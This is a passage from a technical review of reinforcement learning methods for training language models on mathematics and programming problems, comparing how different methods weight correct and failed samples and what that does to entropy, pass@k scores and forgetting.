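The conference version of the paper added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker, general model that should be a harder test. In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues name all three models and report that negative-only training consistently improved on the starting model across the whole range of $k$. But according to third-party notes on the conference paper, every method made Llama worse, and negative-only training did the least damage. The notes also contain at least one mistake about the MATH scores, so the Llama result is uncertain.

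### The conflict over hopeless prompts

Negative-only training keeps the all-wrong prompts whose removal had helped REINFORCE so much in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why the same penalties seemed harmful in one and useful in the other:

| | Xiong and colleagues, removal test | Zhu and colleagues, main results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
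| Training problems | Numina-Math, up to olympiad level | MATH |
| Samples per prompt | 4 | 8 |
| Weight on correct samples | +1 | 0, or +0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE |
| Measure | Reward during training | pass@k on tests |

The first three rows all affect how often a prompt has no correct sample. LLaMA averaged 14.0% on its three tests before training. If its training problems were about as hard, at least 64% of its failed samples came from groups of four in which every sample failed, about twice the share estimated for Qwen on MATH. The true share would be higher because problems vary in difficulty and the hardest ones supply most of these groups. LLaMA was therefore penalised much more often on prompts where it had no correct sample.

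The two experiments also measured different things. Penalties on hopeless prompts could slow the rise in average reward while helping to keep entropy high. This would hurt results in the first experiment but go unnoticed, or even help, in the second. Zhu and colleagues also never claimed that these prompts were useful. Negative-only training may have succeeded despite the prompts, since the comparison includes no version without them.

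GRPO-N, the method of Yao and colleagues, comes close to that missing version. It follows GRPO but keeps only the samples with negative advantages, so prompts with no correct sample drop out. It penalises failures most on prompts that the model usually solves, where the model has a good alternative. In a group of eight, a failure has a weight of −0.38 if seven samples failed and −2.65 if it is the only one. Yao and colleagues report stable gains, competitive with those of the standard methods, and found that training largely preserved the variety of the starting model. In some coding samples, they saw the model write faulty code and then correct it. GRPO rewards all of such an answer, including the faulty part, while GRPO-N does not train on it.

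## How much weight failures should get: tests on more models

Zhu and colleagues tested Weighted-REINFORCE with only one weighting, which gave successes a tenth of the weight of failures. Three later studies varied this balance on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their conclusions differ on how far to favour failures and on whether to do so early or late in training.

### Adding up the weights

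For a group of eight samples with two correct, the rules described so far give these total weights:

| Rule | Total on successes | Total on failures | Successes divided by failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training | 2 | 0 | – |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.2 | 6 | 0.03 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.46 | 3.46 | 1 |

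The last two rules balance in every group. Suppose $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is $c/n$, so each success gets $1-c/n$ and each failure gets $-c/n$. The sizes of the two totals are

$$c\left(1-\frac{c}{n}\right)=\frac{c(n-c)}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (n-c)\,\frac{c}{n}=\frac{c(n-c)}{n}.$$

GRPO gives successes and failures equal total weight because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation scales both totals by the same factor, so they stay equal. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that this balance limits how well GRPO explores.

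Since the balance does not change the direction of a prompt's average update on fresh samples, only experiments can show which balance works best.

### One kind of sample on three models

In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison of positive-only and negative-only training in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-8B-Base (a general model not trained to follow instructions) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (which had already learned to write long solutions by imitating a stronger model). They used DAPO for the runs that trained on both kinds of sample. All runs lasted 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

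| Model | Positive-only | Negative-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guesses answers without reasoning | Produces garbled text | Improves |

Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, negative-only training matched DAPO's pass@32 but did not beat it, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found it ahead of GRPO at large $k$. Tang and colleagues conclude that the earlier result holds only for certain models. The choice of baseline may also matter, because DAPO's higher clipping limit helps keep entropy up, which should make it harder to beat than GRPO at large $k$.

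On the distilled model, training only on successes and training only on failures both did more damage the longer they ran. Training only on failures earned less reward on the training problems than training only on successes, but it led to better accuracy on the validation problems. Zhu and colleagues had seen the same pattern with a different model, so penalties seem to protect against overfitting even where they do harm overall.

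Qwen3-8B-Base failed in a different way under each method. With positive-only training, its reward dropped sharply and then recovered, while its responses became shorter until they contained only a final answer. The verifier gives a lucky guess full credit, and positive-only training never penalises wrong guesses. The missing penalty would not matter on average if the samples came from the current model. However, Tang and colleagues made 16 updates from each batch (Zhu and colleagues made four), so most of their updates used samples from a slightly earlier version of the model.

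With negative-only training, the reward of Qwen3-8B-Base rose and fell without lasting improvement. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to others, until the model often chose irrelevant ones. Zhu and colleagues had seen large gains from the same method on Qwen3-4B, but that model had already been post-trained. A base model has fewer good alternatives when a penalty lowers the probability of its first choice.

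Tang and colleagues also counted short word sequences in the models' answers. Negative-only training produced the largest share of sequences that had never appeared before, and positive-only training produced the largest share that had appeared in earlier correct answers. They interpret the new sequences as a sign that the model discovered new reasoning, but garbled text also consists of new sequences, so the count cannot distinguish useful exploration from nonsense.

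### Half weight for successes

Tang and colleagues then looked for a balance between the extremes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They multiplied the advantages of either the successes or the failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5, and left the other unchanged. More weight on successes raised the training reward faster but lowered entropy and shortened the answers. More weight on failures had the opposite effects.

Only the ratio between the weights on successes and failures seemed to matter. Doubling the weight on successes gave much the same training curves as halving the weight on failures, as expected with the Adam optimiser.

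Validation results were best when successes got half the weight of failures. The nearest other ratios tested were 0.2 and 1, so the best ratio could lie anywhere between those. The experiment covered only one model, and the validation problems came from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

#### Why 0.5 and 0.1 measure different things

The 0.5 used by Tang and colleagues and the 0.1 used by Weighted-REINFORCE multiply different quantities, so they can't be compared directly. Weighted-REINFORCE scales the raw reward, so each success counts 0.1 and each failure 1, regardless of how many samples in the group succeeded. Tang and colleagues scale the advantage, which already depends on that number. In the group with two correct answers, subtracting the mean gives each success three times the weight of each failure, so after halving, each success still has 1.5 times the weight of a failure.

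The totals for a whole group are easier to compare. Under Weighted-REINFORCE, the ratio of the totals is $0.1\,c/(n-c)$, which rises with the success rate. Under the other rule it is always 0.5:

| Correct samples out of eight | Weighted-REINFORCE | GRPO with successes halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The two rules put the same share of their weight on failures when the success rate is 83%. Weighted-REINFORCE puts a much larger share on failures than the other rule does on harder prompts, and a smaller share on easier ones. It also penalises failures on prompts where every sample failed, which the other rule does not. A recommended ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula it is used in and the model's success rate.

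### Which tokens to penalise

A single weight for all failures treats every token of a wrong answer alike. Tang and colleagues next changed the weight of only some tokens. They picked out the 20% of tokens in each answer to which the model gave the highest probability, or the lowest, and multiplied their advantages by 5 or 0.2. Giving these tokens more weight affected entropy as follows:

| Tokens with extra weight | In correct answers | In wrong answers |
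|---|---|---|
| Most probable 20% | Entropy falls faster | Entropy rises |
| Least probable 20% | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

The results for wrong answers match the four-answer example, in which penalising the common mistake C raised entropy and penalising the rare mistake D lowered it. They also help explain why negative-only training usually keeps entropy high, since most penalties on fresh samples fall on likely tokens.

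Tang and colleagues turned this into a training method called A3PO. It follows DAPO but initially doubles the advantage of the least probable 20% of tokens in correct answers and the most probable 20% in wrong answers. The extra weight shrinks by 0.005 per step, so it disappears after 200 of the 300 training steps.

They phase out the heavy penalties because these increase a mismatch between the program that generates the samples and the one that trains the model. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures increased this difference and that giving failures extra weight increased it further, which can make training collapse.

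These are the average scores on three mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

A3PO, which gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and extra penalties to confident mistakes, beat DAPO by 3.3 to 4.6 points. With both changes, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2% on the mathematics tests. Removing either change lowered the average to 50.8%, and removing both lowered it to 48.3%, so the two changes helped equally.

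The absolute scores are probably too high. Tang and colleagues tested each model every five training steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same five tests. Picking the best of up to 60 checkpoints favours lucky results and hides any decline after the chosen checkpoint.

Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about a point on all three models, including the two on which negative-only training had failed. If Tang and colleagues kept the published weight of 0.1 on successes, that small reward was enough to prevent the garbled text.

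### The same settings with different outcomes

In February 2026, Yu and colleagues tested larger departures from GRPO's balance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH, with 1,024 prompts per batch and eight samples per prompt. One version multiplied the advantages of successes by 10, and the other divided them by 10. In the group with two correct samples, dividing by 10 reduces the total weight on successes from 3.46 to 0.35 and leaves the total weight on failures at 3.46.

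On Qwen, the success-heavy version lost entropy fastest and fell well behind at more than 16 attempts on MATH and AIME 2025. The failure-heavy version beat GRPO at every number of attempts on all three tests. Part of the gap between the two versions may come from update size, because the total weight in a group was ten times as large in the success-heavy version, and Adam removes only part of such a difference.

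The methods ranked similarly on Llama, but with 256 attempts every trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. The failure-heavy version lost the least. This fits the uncertain report that every method Zhu and colleagues tested made a larger Llama model worse.

#### Entropy without better answers

Yu and colleagues checked whether higher entropy alone could explain the gain on Qwen. They added an entropy bonus to ordinary GRPO and tuned it until the model's entropy nearly matched that of the failure-heavy run (0.758 against 0.742 at step 105). These are the MATH scores, in per cent:

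| Method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5 | 86.1 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Failure-heavy | 77.2 | 87.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 75.8 | 83.6 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

The bonus produced the same entropy but worse results than GRPO at every number of attempts, and the model often repeated itself. High entropy alone evidently does not make a model solve more problems. The final column needs some caution, because another table in the same paper lists GRPO's pass@256 as 95.0%, which is higher than the failure-heavy score here.

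#### Why unsampled answers gain

The researchers explain the effect of unequal weights with a model in which every complete answer has its own logit. If the samples are all different, one update changes the logit of answer $b$ by

$$\Delta z_b=\eta\,(A_b-C\pi_b),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $C$ is the sum of the advantages in the group, and $A_b$ is zero for an answer that the model did not sample. In GRPO, $C$ is zero, so the logits of unsampled answers stay where they are. With successes at a tenth of their usual weight, $C$ is −3.12 in the group with two correct samples. All unsampled answers then rise in proportion to their probability, and some of them may be correct.

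The formula does not depend on whether an unsampled answer is correct, so the probabilities of wrong ones rise in the same way. GRPO also raises the probability of unsampled answers, without changing their logits, whenever the answers it penalises are more likely on average than those it rewards.

#### The collapse

Yu and colleagues repeated the failure-heavy run with identical settings. One run stayed fairly stable, but the other collapsed after about step 78, when the number of problems with no correct sample began to swing widely and climb, eventually passing 110. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the difference between them shows that a single good run is weak evidence that a weighting will train stably.

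Penalties on hopeless prompts may have caused the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw, but they cannot directly explain this collapse, because these runs used GRPO's advantages. Yu and colleagues instead suspect that confident mistakes caused it. In their formula, the term $-C\pi_b$ can outweigh the penalty on a very likely wrong answer and raise its logit. This should be rare for a whole answer. In the group with six failures, the logit of a wrong answer with a probability of 90% would rise only if that answer made up four or fewer of the six, and an answer that common would usually make up nearly all of them.

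#### A weight that changes during training

Their remedy, A-GRAE, lets the weights change. On MATH, it multiplies the advantages of successes by the average reward of the current batch. If the model solves 60% of its samples, successes get 60% of their usual weight, and the two sides approach balance as the model improves. A second part moves the emphasis from easy prompts to hard ones over the same period. The scores on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

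| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| A-GRAE, success weights only | 77.6 | 97.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 |
| A-GRAE, both parts | 78.3 | 96.5 | 11.3 | 56.7 |

Changing only the weight of successes gave the best results with 256 attempts, and emphasising difficulty slightly improved accuracy with one attempt. The comparison with Weighted-REINFORCE is less certain, because its four scores match, to the first decimal, those that Zhu and colleagues had already published. A new training run would be unlikely to match all four so closely.

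### More weight on failures in programming

In July 2026, Decugis and colleagues tested the balance between successes and failures on programming problems. They trained two models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, on 25,000 competition problems. At the start, about 30% of the smaller model's training samples were correct, compared with about 50% of the larger model's. To compare how fast entropy fell under each rule, they adjusted the learning rate for each one so that larger weights did not also lead to larger steps.

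One of their rules subtracts the mean, as GRPO does, and then doubles the weight of every failure. This is the same ratio of 0.5 that had worked best for Tang and colleagues. The scores of the 7B model, in per cent, were:

| Test | Balanced, pass@1 | Failures doubled, pass@1 | Balanced, pass@100 | Failures doubled, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
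| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.6 | 53.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

Doubling the penalties raised pass@1 on three of the four tests but lowered pass@100 on all four. In Zhu and Yu's mathematics experiments, by contrast, heavier penalties seemed to help mainly when a model got many attempts. The differences are small, and the AIME scores have standard deviations of up to about five points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single difference.

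Decugis and colleagues found that, across the rules they compared, entropy closely followed the balance between successes and failures but was unrelated to pass@100. Rules that favoured failures kept entropy high but still lost variety in their correct answers. The entropy bonus that Yu and colleagues tested also failed. Both results suggest that entropy is a poor substitute for measuring pass@k.

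#### A single direction of change

To find out what went wrong, the researchers subtracted each model's starting weights from its trained weights. They looked most closely at the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. In the 7B models trained with extra weight on failures, this layer accounted for about 90% of the total change, compared with under 10% in balanced training. Between 78% and 96% of the layer's change followed one pattern, which mostly lowered the scores of tokens unrelated to code, such as Chinese or Russian text. In balanced training that share was about 61%.

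Decugis and colleagues propose that this happens because failures have less in common than successes. When training adds up penalties on many different mistakes, the parts specific to each mistake largely cancel and the shared part remains. Here the shared part amounts to "write less text that isn't code", which is quick to learn and improves the reward early but doesn't help with harder problems. Measurements of the models' internal states support this explanation. After the researchers removed the main shared direction, successes resembled one another 2.4 to 4.4 times as much as failures did.

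They also tested how much the model depended on its last layers by periodically moving the last four back towards their starting values. This erased most of the gains from training with doubled penalties, but it helped balanced GRPO.

The pattern was weaker in the 32-billion-parameter model, where it accounted for 46% of the output layer's change. But that run multiplied the weight on failures by only 1.25, so the milder imbalance, as well as the larger model, may explain the smaller effect.

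#### FADE

Decugis and colleagues combined their findings in FADE, which adjusts two settings during training:

1. It begins with equal totals on successes and failures. When entropy falls below a target, usually half its starting value, it increases the weight on failures, up to 3.3 times.
2. It begins with most of its emphasis on hard problems, and moves towards problems of medium difficulty as the model improves. The change starts when the model solves a third of its samples and ends at 60%.

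These are the scores on LiveCodeBench v6, in per cent. The middle row keeps equal totals throughout and has a fixed emphasis on hard problems:

| Method | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Fixed emphasis on hard problems | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

On the 7B model, emphasising hard problems was enough by itself to produce 2.9 of FADE's 3.3-point gain in pass@1 and 3.5 of its 5.7-point gain in pass@100. Which prompts the model learned from therefore seems to have mattered more than the balance within each prompt. Adjusting that balance still mattered, because entropy collapsed without it. FADE also reached its best pass@1 earlier than the best fixed rule did, by 20,000 steps on the 7B model and 2,000 steps on the 32B model.

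FADE and A-GRAE change their weights in opposite directions. A-GRAE favours failures early and then approaches balance, while FADE starts balanced and favours failures only after entropy has dropped. A-GRAE also moves from easy prompts to hard ones, while FADE moves from hard to medium. These differences may be due to the starting models, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with a much higher success rate on mathematics problems than the 7B programming model did on programming problems. Neither group tried the other's schedule on its own models.

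## Same prompts, same checker: the October 2026 counting experiment

The studies of weighting compared versions of reinforcement learning, but in October 2026 Chaudhry, of Purdue University, again compared GRPO with filtered training. Both methods used the same prompts, the same verifier and, on two of three prompt sets, the same number of samples. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. But it also trained on much fresher samples, so its lead does not measure how much the failed samples add.

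### The problems

In each problem, the model must filter a range of whole numbers, usually transform those that remain, and give a single number as the answer. One of the hard problems starts with the integers from 3 to 51. The model must keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median, using the lower value if there are two middle values. The filters leave 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. Squaring and reversing turns these into 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. A program computes the correct answer by carrying out the same steps.

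The task comes from *Learning from Less* (2026), in which Bauer, Walshe and colleagues trained a model on it with GRPO. On easy questions, models trained on easy problems needed 500 of them to match a model trained on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. Chaudhry wanted to know whether filtered training would also benefit from mixed data, and whether GRPO's advantage comes only from its choice of prompts, since it learns nothing from a prompt whose samples are all right or all wrong. If so, filtered training should catch up when it gets only prompts with both right and wrong samples.

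The untrained model answered every problem eight times. A problem counted as easy if at least six answers were correct, as medium if two to five were, and as hard if at most one was. Chaudhry then made three training sets:

| Training set | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mixed | 33 | 33 | 34 | 100 |
| Curated | 26 | 33 | 14 | 73 |

The curated set contained the mixed-set problems that the model had solved between one and seven times out of eight. The main test had 300 new problems, 100 from each level. A second test had 200 problems with wider ranges and more steps than any in training.

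### Training and tuning

The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. Chaudhry trained it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction to it. The trained model uses

$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Here $r$ was 64 and $\alpha$ was 16. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but its $B$ and $A$ together have only 512,000. Slides from Snorkel AI on the earlier study, which used the same two values, put the total at about 100 million trainable parameters.

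Chaudhry used RFT for filtered training. The untrained model answered each prompt 192 times, and the program removed failures and duplicates, then fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight new answers to each of eight prompts. Both methods therefore drew 19,200 samples on 100 prompts. On the 73 curated prompts, RFT drew 14,016 samples and GRPO still drew 19,200.

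RFT had 27 tuning runs, nine for each prompt set, with different learning rates and numbers of passes. GRPO had none, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain RFT's lower scores. However, most of GRPO's settings came from the earlier study of the same task.

### Registered and later comparisons

Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and predictions before any training run. A difference would count if it was more than twice the variation between random seeds on the main test and had the same sign on the harder test. The registered plan covered three comparisons: mixed against easy prompts within each method, curated against mixed prompts for RFT, and GRPO against RFT on the curated prompts. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons between GRPO and RFT after seeing the test results.

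The untrained model solved 67.3% of the main test when it always picked its most likely next token. After training, the averages over three seeds were, in per cent:

| Training set | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead, in points | Samples, RFT / GRPO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 19,200 / 19,200 | Added later |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 19,200 / 19,200 | Added later |
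| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 14,016 / 19,200 | Registered |

The only registered comparison between the methods is also the only one where GRPO had more samples, although the registered text specified equal sampling budgets. GRPO's lead was nearly as large on the other two sets, so the extra samples probably explain little of it.

RFT hardly improved on the untrained model, so GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as GRPO's whole gain from training. This makes RFT a weak baseline here. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, filtered training with regular resampling produced large gains and nearly tied with GRPO. Chaudhry therefore claims only that GRPO beat this RFT recipe at this budget.

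When the model sampled its answers at random instead of always picking the most likely token, RFT did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. GRPO reached 70% to 77%. But a control run that rewarded any finished answer in a recognised format, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so RFT's gain could come from better formatting alone.

Another control trained the model using GRPO with random rewards. Accuracy on the main test fell to 47.7%, almost 20 points below the untrained model's. Random rewards and penalties should cancel on average, so the drop suggests how much damage noisy updates alone can do. However, Chaudhry ran each control only once.

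#### Answers that ran out of room

Training and testing both had a limit of 4,352 tokens, and an answer that reached it counted as wrong. GRPO made answers longer, so more of them reached the limit. On the main test, 8.7% of its answers did so after training on the mixed set, compared with 2.0% for RFT. The registered rules required a warning for any run with more than 5% of its answers cut off, and every GRPO run on the mixed and curated sets exceeded that threshold.

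The cut-off answers probably make GRPO's lead look smaller than it is. Doubling the length limit at test time widened that lead on the curated set to 15.0 points. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

The harder test is much less informative because between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, depending on the run. Chaudhry draws no conclusions from the test's scores. The test's limitations also weaken the registered criterion, which relied on it to confirm the direction of each difference.

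### Where the gain came from

The untrained model solved 92% of the easy test problems, and the trained models solved between 92% and 97%. The trained models differed mainly on the 100 hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of these, and the RFT models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO solved 40.7% after training on easy prompts, 52.7% after training on curated prompts and 58.0% after training on mixed prompts. Hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's total gain on the mixed set.

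RFT had few hard examples to learn from. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but yielded only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in RFT's training data, less than 8%. Five of the 100 prompts yielded no correct answers.

GRPO weights prompts more evenly than RFT. If one answer out of eight is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, it gives each a weight of 0.38, for the same total of 2.65. The two prompts therefore count equally, whereas in RFT the easier one counts seven times as much. This difference does not depend on penalising failed samples, and a filtered method could reproduce it by giving more weight to rare successes. Chaudhry suggests a similar change, capping the number of correct answers kept from each prompt, but did not test it.

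GRPO's fresh samples also help with hard prompts. About 9% of the untrained model's answers to these prompts passed RFT's filter, leaving roughly 17 examples per prompt. That number stays fixed during training, whereas under GRPO the model produces more correct answers to a prompt as it gets better at it.

#### Choosing the prompts in advance

Chaudhry had predicted that training RFT on the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with them than with the mixed set. Curating had removed 20 of the 34 hard prompts, and RFT still drew most of its data from the prompts that were easiest for the model. The drop may mean little, because running the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points.

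For GRPO, the curated and mixed sets gave nearly the same result, which makes sense because GRPO already ignores uniform groups. On the mixed set, the share of uniform groups rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. The set of prompts GRPO ignores therefore changes as the model learns, and a list fixed beforehand cannot reproduce that.

The evidence on mixed difficulty is weaker. RFT scored 3.7 points higher with mixed prompts than with easy ones, which met the registered criterion. GRPO gained 4.4 points, but its results on easy prompts varied too much between seeds for the gain to meet the criterion.

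#### Reliability and coverage

GRPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. On the first 100 test problems, the untrained model had a pass@64 of 98.0%, compared with 95.7% to 96.7% for the GRPO models and 94.0% to 96.3% for the RFT models. With eight attempts, GRPO did raise the score, from 80.3% to between 87% and 93%.

None of the methods could have extended coverage much, because the untrained model left only two of the 100 problems unsolved. Chaudhry notes that the result agrees with a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that RLVR makes a model better at what it can already do without expanding what it can do. The experiment is a weak test of that finding, however. The differences between GRPO and RFT are also too small to show that penalties protected coverage in this experiment.

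Results were closer together on a different kind of task, a set of 500 GSM8K word problems. The untrained model scored 88.0%, RFT about 91% to 92% and GRPO about 93%. The run that rewarded only formatting scored 93.2%, so these gains may not reflect better reasoning. Chaudhry trained only one model, using only LoRA and counting problems, so GRPO's lead could be quite different in other setups.

### Three rounds of fresh samples

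RFT trained on answers from the untrained model, while GRPO used new answers at every step. To see how much this mattered, Chaudhry also ran RFT in three rounds on the curated prompts. Round one used samples from the untrained model, and rounds two and three used samples from the latest trained model. The three-round version raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead.

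It would be wrong to credit penalties with the other 7.7 points, because several differences remain:

| | RFT | RFT in three rounds | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main test | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Times the program drew samples | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| Total samples | 14,016 | 14,016 | 19,200 |
| Failed samples | Dropped | Dropped | Penalised |
| Extra weight for rare successes | No | No | Yes |
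| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |

Sampling 300 times might recover much more than 3.2 points. In *DeepSeekMath*, online RFT clearly outperformed offline RFT when fresher samples were the only difference. But the 3.2 points may not all come from freshness, since the three-round version also made more updates and trained on more correct answers. Chaudhry did not compare GRPO with a method that also samples at every step but drops its failures, which would be the most useful comparison.

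### Forgetting with and without penalties

An earlier experiment did make that comparison, though mainly to study forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of the samples | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
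| Other models, collected beforehand | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE uses rewards of 1 and 0, which amounts to filtered training with fresh samples at every step. SimPO, which is related to DPO, raises the probability of a correct answer compared with a wrong one. The researchers trained models with many settings for each method, then compared how much accuracy the models lost on six unrelated benchmarks at a given level of chemistry skill.

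1–0 REINFORCE preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. Models trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning, even though SimPO also uses wrong answers. Training on fresh samples therefore protected the old skills, with or without penalties for wrong answers. In a concurrent study, Lai and colleagues had attributed this protection to the negative examples.

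#### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model, which they measured as the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models.

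Filtering a model's own samples makes a particularly small change. In the four-answer example, A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If the program keeps only correct samples, two thirds of them will be A and one third B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only correct answers, this one is closest to the original model. The distance is

$$\tfrac23\log\frac{2/3}{0.2}+\tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{0.1}=\log\frac{1}{0.3}=1.20.$$

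If another model supplied the training answers and always wrote B, the distance would be $\log(1/0.1)$ = 2.30. Both sets of answers are all correct, but training on the other model's answers requires a much larger change.

They also prove that reinforcement learning ends at the closest fully correct model, under assumptions that real networks do not meet. For example, the proof assumes that each step fits the filtered distribution almost exactly, whereas an actual update only moves the model towards it.

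The digit experiment supports this more directly. The researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least and trained it on those with ordinary supervised learning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, although this training used no penalties and no samples drawn during training. Frequent sampling is therefore one way to keep the change small, but in a simple task well-chosen fixed examples can do better.

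### Accuracy with fresh samples on both sides

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the same idea on larger models and also reported how much the models learned. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE using rewards of 1 and 0. In percentage points, the gains on the trained task and the average losses on other tasks were:

| Model and trained task | Gain, REINFORCE | Gain, GRPO | Loss, REINFORCE | Loss, GRPO |
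|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 17.8 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 8.6 | 14.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 7.5 | 60.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 5.7 | 17.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 6.4 | 8.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 11.9 | 29.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Both methods caused almost no forgetting in four of the six rows, and REINFORCE caused somewhat more than GRPO in the two instruction-following rows. Models learned more with GRPO in every row, by 0.6 to 52.9 points. Both methods used fresh samples, so freshness cannot explain the difference.

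The penalties might explain GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, but GRPO also takes larger steps on hard prompts. With one correct answer in a group of five, GRPO gives the success a weight of 2 and each failure −0.5, while REINFORCE gives the success 1 and each failure 0. On fresh samples, GRPO's average update for such a prompt is 2.5 times as large. Chen and colleagues list a single learning rate for each model, so REINFORCE may have trailed partly because it learned too slowly to catch up in two passes through the data.

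They also found a weaker link between drift and forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. When they trained a small Llama model on general knowledge, training on a larger model's answers moved it further than training on its own filtered answers, but it lost less on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6). For filtered training, drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data was enough to remove most of the forgetting.

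*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a tighter test of GRPO's weights. Its simplest method samples one answer per prompt and gives it a weight of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A second version samples seven more answers to calculate GRPO's advantage for the first one, but still trains only on the first. Both versions therefore train on the same number of fresh answers, and only the second penalises wrong ones.

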